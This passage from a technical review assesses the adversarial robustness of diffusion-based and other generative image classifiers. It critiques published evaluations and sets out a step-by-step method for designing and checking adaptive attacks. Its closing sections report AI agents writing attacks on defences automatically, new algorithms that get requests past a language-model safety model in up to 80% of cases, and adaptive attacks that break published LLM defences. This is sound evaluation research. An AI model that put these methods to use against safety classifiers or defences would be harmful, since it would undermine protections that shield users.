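where y is the true class and x′ the altered image. The first term makes the classifier reject the true class. The second makes the image likely under the model without a label, so that the optimisation has little left to improve. They tried λ = 0, 1 and 10 for each image and counted a success if any of the three worked.

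The idea suits the defence well, but the attack left accuracy at 77.54%, slightly higher than the 75.67% under BPDA. With λ = 0, the second term disappears and the attack is an ordinary one. Adding two more attempts can't make an attack weaker, so the Lagrange attack should have done at least as well as BPDA, but it fooled about ten fewer images. Random variation may explain some of this, or the ordinary attack inside it may have been weaker than the BPDA attack. Either way, the result is weak evidence about whether high-likelihood adversarial images exist.

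The fixed weights are another limitation. If λ is too small, the optimisation undoes the perturbation, and if it is too large, the attack uses its budget to make the image likely. The best balance probably differs between images, so searching for it separately on each one, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, would be a stronger test.

### Steady gradients and other checks

Chen and colleagues next tested whether randomness or vanishing gradients had protected the classifier. They computed gradients ten times for each of 100 images and compared their directions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.98, where 1 means an identical direction. By their measure, DiffPure's gradients were more than 640 times as random. Robust accuracy on 64 images was 68.75% whether they averaged over one, five or ten draws. The gradients were about as large as those of adversarially trained networks.

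These checks make random or vanishing gradients an unlikely explanation, but the gradients could still be consistently wrong. BPDA leaves the optimisation out of its gradient calculation, so its gradients can be nearly identical from run to run even if the optimisation changes the direction the attacker should take.

The attacks reduced the accuracy of the multi-head network trained with a classification loss to zero, which is better evidence that they worked. But this network was an easier target, because it could no longer denoise and the images it generated looked like noise.

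Some other results suggest that the attacks were weak. Tramèr and colleagues had broken GBZ by copying the features of another image. Chen and colleagues followed them by trying to match the class scores of a clean image from another class, but accuracy was 90.04%, slightly above the 89.85% on clean images. They found this surprising and suggested that the Lagrange attack was better suited to the task. Matching ten scores at the end of the calculation is also much less direct than copying the features that determine them.

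StAdv, the image-bending attack that DiffPure resisted poorly, left the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy unchanged at 93.55%, while it reduced most adversarially trained networks to about 5%. Such a complete failure is more likely to mean that the attack did not work properly than that diffusion classifiers tolerate bending better. Chen and colleagues rely partly on this result when they report that their classifier withstands unfamiliar kinds of attack.

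They also placed DiffPure in front of the diffusion classifier and measured 69.92%. DiffPure with an ordinary classifier scored 53.52% in the same comparison, but their stronger attack elsewhere in the paper reduced it to 44.53%. A similarly stronger attack might lower the other figures too.

### The optimal model's 100%

Chen and colleagues use a theoretical result to argue that better diffusion models would make better classifiers. For a finite set of images, they derive the noise prediction with the smallest possible error. The resulting classifier compares the input with a weighted average of the stored images in each class, giving most weight to those closest to the input. AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255, did not fool this classifier on any image.

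However, the stored images include the test set with its correct labels, so the classifier can compare an altered test image with the original. A perturbation within the 8/255 limit has an L2 length of at most 1.74, which is small compared with the distance between two different photographs. The altered image therefore remains far closer to its original than to nearly any other image, and the classifier in effect looks up the original's label.

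The 100% result shows that the scoring rule itself causes no errors when the model already contains the correct answer. It does not measure how well a trained model could label images it has never seen, even if that model had the lowest possible error on its training images.

### Adversarial images made for another network

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports even higher robustness for a diffusion classifier, but its attacks never used that classifier's gradients. The researchers built the classifier from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image model, with the class names as text prompts. They made all the adversarial images by attacking a separate network, ResNet50, and then tested the diffusion classifier on them. The paper describes some of these attacks as white-box, but they were white-box only for ResNet50.

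At an L∞ limit of 0.05, the diffusion classifier correctly labelled 79.52% of the AutoAttack images and 42.30% of the PGD images. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so a direct attack on the diffusion classifier should give the opposite order. One likely reason is that AutoAttack stops once it has fooled ResNet50, while PGD uses all 40 steps to increase the loss. Images that fool one network by a wide margin tend to transfer better to others.

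The paper also presents Truth Maximization, which trains the diffusion model to denoise adversarial images when given the correct label. This raised accuracy to 82.81% on the AutoAttack images and from 42.30% to 70.02% on the PGD images. But the training images came from the same kind of attack as the test images, so the model may have learned to handle perturbations made against ResNet50 without becoming more robust to perturbations made against the diffusion model itself. The researchers also used test accuracy to choose how long to train. It peaked after 200 training steps and then declined.

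These results can't be compared with the 75.67%, even though the perturbation limit of 0.05 is larger than 8/255. The tests of deep Bayes showed that adversarial examples transfer poorly between discriminative and generative classifiers. The plain diffusion classifier's 35.94% is a better guide, because Chen and colleagues attacked it directly and could compute gradients through all of it.

### Certified bounds

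Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that a diffusion classifier's probabilities cannot change abruptly as the image changes. The scores average over Gaussian noise, so a small shift of the image only slightly changes the set of noisy images that the network receives. Unlike a test against an attack, the proof does not depend on whether the attack was strong enough.

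Suppose no class probability can change by more than L per unit of L2 distance. If the leading class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, an attacker has to move the image by at least

R = (p₁ − p₂) / 2L

to change the label. Even with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, this formula gives a radius of only 0.39 for the diffusion classifier. In practice the average was 0.156, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by less than one brightness level. The bound is loose because it assumes that the probabilities change at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary.

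Randomised smoothing gives larger radii. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The guaranteed radius is

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are now shares of the vote and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90% of the votes against 10% is safe up to a distance of 0.64. Because the method can test only a finite number of copies, it uses cautious estimates of the shares, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

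The ordinary diffusion classifier is designed for clean images and would do badly on these noisy copies, so the researchers derived an ELBO for noisy images. The best version of their classifier first estimates the clean image without using a label. It then adds more noise, denoises the result under each class label, and picks the class whose results are closest to the first estimate. The table shows the share of images that this classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that holds to at least the stated radius.

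| Dataset | L2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the results at the two smaller radii were about six points better than those of the previous best method, which used extra training data. The computation is enormous. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, the classifier runs its network 100 million times for one image. (The paper gives a figure of one billion, which doesn't match its own formula.)

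The guarantees are evidence that diffusion classifiers can be robust, but they do not support the 75.67% figure. They apply to the smoothed classifier, which has no likelihood maximisation step, and they cover L2 perturbations. An L2 radius of 0.5 covers all L∞ perturbations only up to 2.3/255, and a radius of 1.0 covers them up to 4.6/255. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker can move the image by an L2 distance of up to 1.74, well beyond the largest radius in the table.

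### Newer classifiers and the 75.67% figure

*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) describes a related design that uses a frozen diffusion model only as a feature extractor. Noised images pass through the model, and a small classifier is trained on its internal features. The design tests whether the features themselves are robust, but it is not a generative classifier because it doesn't compare likelihoods.

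Measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. One simple version had 77% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and the same accuracy after ten steps of PGD. Twenty steps reduced it to 49%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 5%. A more complex version kept 56% under AutoAttack but only 39% under 20 steps of PGD, so its robust accuracy can't be as high as 56%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* later found that averaging gradients over the random noise substantially lowered the accuracy of such classifiers. With fixed noise, the features were more robust to small perturbations than those of an ordinary network, but competitive results still required adversarial training.

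Other researchers have returned to autoregressive models, which compute a likelihood without repeated denoising. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses a model that represents an image as 680 discrete tokens, ordered from coarse to fine, and multiplies their probabilities much as PixelCNN does with pixels. The classifier first compares all classes using only the coarse tokens, then examines the best candidates in more detail. On 100 ImageNet classes, its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.3% for a diffusion classifier that needed 89 times as much computation.

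The tokens could create problems for both the defender and the attacker. When the researchers added a little noise to the features from which the model computes its tokens, 69% of the tokens changed, and so did the likelihood, although the decoded image looked almost the same. Averaging over several noisy versions raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%, so these changes had been causing errors even without an attacker. But rounding features to tokens also blocks gradients, which alone could easily make standard PGD fail. The paper's main experiments test unusual photographs and drawings, not adversarial perturbations, so they don't show which effect matters more.

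The same is true of Li and colleagues' work on text and image classifiers. On a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, their diffusion classifier reached 79.4% accuracy on the hardest group of images, compared with 32.2% for a standard network. They note that robustness to adversarial examples doesn't translate into robustness to such changes in the data. There is also no good reason to assume that a classifier that handles these changes well will resist adversarial examples.

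The Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.67% still comes from its designers' own BPDA attack, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench doesn't rank defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them, and this classifier uses both. In February 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* cited the classifier as an example of adversarial robustness but did not test it again. The same paper reported 72.03% for an adversarially trained network at the same L∞ limit, with higher clean accuracy and only one network pass per image. The Robust Diffusion Classifier's lead of 3.6 points is less than twice the standard error of a test on 512 images, and a better attack would eliminate it by making the classifier misclassify 19 more of those images.

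## How to design and check an attack on a generative classifier

Standard attacks struggled with nearly all the models described so far, but the obstacle was rarely the same.

| Model | Inference step | What hindered standard attacks | Remedy | Fall in measured robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Latent search for each class | Missing gradient | Estimated gradients; unrolling the end of the search | Partial for L2, nearly total for L∞ |
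| Defense-GAN | Latent search, then an ordinary classifier | Missing gradient; BPDA a poor approximation | Searching over codes with added noise; unrolling | Nearly total at a large L2 budget |
| GBZ | Encoder, random codes, four score terms | Unbalanced terms; randomness | Attacking the label term; copying features | Nearly total |
| Conditional flows with a detector | One exact pass | A detector penalty that was hard to optimise | Boundary Attack from a real image of another class | Total on CIFAR-10, partial on MNIST |
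| Score-based classifier | Differential equation for each class | Cost | Adjoint gradients on a few images | Total |
| DiffPure | Adding noise, then denoising | Inaccurate gradients; memory; randomness | Checkpointing; a shorter denoising process | Partial |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | Optimising the input, then averaging denoising errors | Memory; randomness | BPDA, with exact gradients for one move only | None so far |

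The last row may only reflect a lack of independent testing. No single remedy works in every row, and Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defences they studied. But an attacker can look for the right remedy in much the same way each time:

1. Write down what the code computes.
2. Find the term that decides the label.
3. Work out how that term depends on the image, directly and through the search.
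4. Choose a gradient that fits.
5. Average over the defence's random draws.
6. Include any detector in the objective.
7. Start from both the clean image and a generated one, and keep the better result.

### From the code to the decisive term

Tramèr and colleagues worked from GBZ's source code and found it more useful than the theory in the paper. The theory describes GBZ as a product of probabilities, but the source code computes a sum of four numbers for each random code, which an attacker can print and compare. Source code can also contain details that matter only to an attacker. One of the other defences passed its output through log(exp(y)), and removing that line broke the defence. The operation changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradients numerically unstable.

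A large term does not necessarily matter, because only differences between classes affect the label. Suppose the reconstruction error is 300 under the true class and 299 under a wrong one, while the label cross-entropy is 0.1 and 8. The cross-entropy decides the result because it differs by 7.9 between the classes, while the reconstruction error differs by only 1. A term with a large gradient can also pull an attack in a poor direction. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes an attack designed for such imbalances that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

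The attacker also needs a loss whose highest values correspond to successful attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used losses without this property, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. The Lagrange attack on the Robust Diffusion Classifier has this fault when its weight λ is too large, because likely images can then score higher than misclassified ones.

### Choosing a gradient

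If a class score s depends on the image x and on the code z* that the search returns, its gradient has two parts:

∇s = (∂z*/∂x)ᵀ · ∂s/∂z + ∂s/∂x

The first part is zero for ABS at an exact optimum. The second is zero for Defense-GAN because its label depends on the image only through z*.

A generative classifier can also have Defense-GAN's problem. Chen and colleagues describe a VAE with one generator for all classes and a separate Gaussian for each class in the latent space. The classifier searches for the code that best reproduces the image, then returns the class whose Gaussian gives that code the highest density. They list this classifier as a target for their inversion attack but did not test the attack on it.

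For example, suppose the generator turns a code z into a single pixel of brightness 2z, and the Gaussians for two classes are centred on 0 and 1 with variance 1. For an input of brightness x, the search returns z* = x/2, and the second class leads by z* − 0.5 in log-likelihood, so its lead grows by 0.5 per unit of brightness. An attacker who held the code fixed, as the ABS shortcut allows, would compute a gradient of zero. BPDA with the identity function doesn't help, because the classifier takes the code as input, not a cleaned image. The attacker could instead unroll the search or use an encoder as the substitute in the backward pass.

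If the whole defence is differentiable, exact gradients are the best starting point, with checkpointing if memory is short. If they take too much compute, some approximations are better than treating the entire optimisation as the identity. Croce and colleagues attacked a purifier that adjusts the image in several steps by averaging the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images. This lowered accuracy from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%. The original figure came from a single-step attack on the classifier without its purifier, so averaging may account for only part of the drop. The Robust Diffusion Classifier also produces intermediate images, so the same method would be worth trying there.

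An exact gradient can be a poor guide for an attack if it holds only over a tiny region. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so changing the image by less than 0.1% can make the class scores jump. They estimated the average gradient around the image from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the attack budget. Attacking with this estimate reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. A latent search that switches between distant codes can cause similar jumps in the class scores.

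### Randomness and detectors

Averaging over random draws helps only if the attacker averages the right objective. Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change too much. Its designers had already tried PGD with EOT. That attack had little success because PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, and averaging over noise doesn't correct this.

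Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's class scores match those of a clean image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

Croce and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed to see how much a defence's robustness depends on randomness. One purifier they tested had 58.4% robust accuracy with random draws and 56.4% with a fixed seed, so randomness contributed little.

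The second starting point, inside the generator's range, helps when gradients near the clean image are too poor to guide the attack out of the true class. If there is a detector, starting from a real image of another class may work better, as it did for the flows.

### Signs of a weak attack

With a large enough budget, every attack should succeed. On MNIST, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. No classifier can then exceed about 11% accuracy, the share of images showing the most common digit. If accuracy under an attack stays above that, the attack has missed adversarial examples that can be found without optimisation.

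Another sign of a weak attack is that a gradient-based attack does worse than a gradient-free one, or a many-step attack does worse than a single-step one. Tramèr and colleagues also compare attacks designed for an L∞ limit with attacks that minimise the L2 norm, such as DeepFool in its usual form. The L2 attacks should do much worse under an L∞ limit, so if the results are close, the L∞ attacks are probably underperforming.

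The attacker should also plot the loss at every step. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps on the defence whose scores jumped, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. The original evaluation had used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, although restarts often lower accuracy by ten points or more.

A weak attack may show none of these signs. The evaluation of the noise-based detector showed no clear warning signs, partly because its designers reported so few results. On GBZ, gradient-based attacks beat gradient-free ones, as they should, but were still much too weak.

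### Planted adversarial examples

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a test that keeps the whole classifier except its last layer:

1. Take a clean image and draw many random points well inside the perturbation budget, plus at least one at its edge.
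2. Pass all of them through the network up to the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from those at the edge. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class classifier, starting from the clean image.
5. Give a random search about as many tries.

Each edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound attack should find one. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the passing score is at least 0.95. The random search shows whether the test is too easy. The test gets harder with more inner points and easier with more edge points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the random search then does about as well, the attack has probably failed.

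The test has two versions for a defence with a detector. In one, the planted examples must get past the detector. In the other, the detector must reject them, and the attack succeeds only if it finds a rejected image. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. One of the remaining two scored 0.04, and its code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With the statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector that the original attack had ignored, and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A feature-matching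 attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the designers aimed an otherwise sound attack away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't catch this error because its two-class classifier always labels the clean image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

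All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the result measures how often the test detects a weak attack but not how often it would reject a good one. Four improved attacks also failed the test even though they had broken their defences. A low score therefore means that a stronger attack may exist, but the current one may still break the defence.

Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the test may be difficult or impossible to adapt to classifiers that compare likelihoods, because they have no last layer to replace. It suits Defense-GAN and DiffPure better, since both end in an ordinary classifier. But DiffPure's random noise could make it hard to train a new layer that separates the points perfectly.

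For ABS, a tester could add an eleventh class containing only one image, placed at the edge of the budget, though Zimmermann and colleagues do not propose this. With a suitable constant added to the new class's score, the clean image would keep its label and the planted image would get a different one. The attack would still have to handle the latent search for the true class, but the new class would need no search, so this would be a fairly easy test.

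### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Croce and colleagues' 2022 re-evaluation is the broadest evidence on defences that run an iterative procedure, such as optimisation, before classifying an input. It covers nine defences, most of them not generative, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255 unless the table gives a different limit.

| What the defence does | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Inference time |
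|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation inside the network (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects inner activations (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
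| Takes one step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes the image look unperturbed to a second network | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores the image's natural structure | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Denoises with a score-based model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Croce and colleagues measured the 34.5% in the second row when they rebuilt the defence and repeated the original attack. The defence's designers had reported 50%.

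Croce and colleagues conclude that four defences weakened a classifier that was already robust. The evidence is clearest for the defence that makes images look unperturbed, where the drop was 5.5 points. The drops for the other three were one to two points, which could be noise in a test on about 1,000 images. SODEF probably did weaken the classifier, though, because Lee and Kim later found a larger drop with exact gradients. The defence that raises the loss for all classes made no real difference to two other classifiers.

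A software default caused some of the inflated results. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so researchers who ran it on the classifier alone and then tested the full defence on its output were often testing on clean images. SODEF scored 60.9% on AutoAttack's output but 52.2% on images from a PGD variant that always returned its best attempt.

An optimisation can block attacks without protecting the classifier, as with the defence that raises confidence in the current label. This defence pushes the image towards the label the classifier already gives it, so it almost never changes a decision. However, it flattens the loss, which hinders gradient attacks and attacks that use class scores. A decision-based attack, which needs only the label, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

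Croce and colleagues recommend a sequence of attacks that extends the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. It begins with images made to fool the underlying classifier, including failed attempts with a high loss. Black-box attacks come next, then attacks that use exact gradients through the full defence, then several forms of BPDA if those gradients fail.

### AI agents that write attacks

AI agents have automated some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published image defences, plus 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and counts as breaking a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half the level on clean images.

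The agent works in four stages: it gets the defence to run on an image, makes the defence differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and runs a full iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. So 20 attempts failed before the agent computed any gradient, and another 18 failed to produce a useful one.

Generative classifiers are likely to be difficult at both points. The agent sometimes rejected a correct copy of a randomised defence because the outputs did not match exactly. When gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, it never found the correct fix. Giving it the defence's paper did not help, and giving it a published attack on the same defence made no significant difference.

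In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones, and the best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. These results are from July 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so current agents can probably break more. The researchers caution that the best version of a defence broken in the benchmark may still be robust, since some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

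By March 2026, agents were also inventing attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents improved on more than 30 existing algorithms for attacking language models. Against one safety model, the new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests, compared with at most 50% for the existing ones.

### Tailored attacks and the worst result

A tailored attack is not always stronger than a general one. Schott and colleagues found that Latent Descent did worse on ABS than attacks that did not use the classifier's structure. The designers of two of the nine defences in the 2022 re-evaluation also reported that their adaptive attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same for SmoothLLM, which protects a language model by running it on randomly altered copies of a prompt.

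Croce and colleagues treat such a result as a warning, though it could also mean that the defence gives a tailored attack nothing extra to exploit. They were right about both defences they re-tested. For the one that makes images look unperturbed, ordinary attacks on the classifier alone left 56.0% accuracy, while their own attack on the full defence left 43.8%. An adaptive attacker can always use the image from the ordinary attack, so a tailored attack that does worse is incomplete. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a larger gap for language models. Its adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, mostly with success rates above 90%, where the original papers had reported rates near zero.

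The safest policy is to run many attacks and count an image as robust only if they all fail on it. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 correctly classified images, and another fools it on a different 40. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, and so is the average, but only 20% of the images withstand both. Because adding attacks can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it, a fair comparison also requires similar effort in attacking each defence.

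If a defence is random, even harmless images produce errors by chance when tried enough times, as they did with GBZ. The tester should therefore choose the most promising adversarial images first, then score them on new random draws.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) follows this approach in testing defences for AI agents that read web pages. It takes the worst result over three attacks, scored on new noise. Accuracy with the purifier SSNI fell from 45% under the weakest attack, which doesn't target the defence, to 30% in the worst case, but with only 20 pages, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. For JPEG compression, tested on 60 pages, the drop from 40.0% to 8.3% is much clearer.
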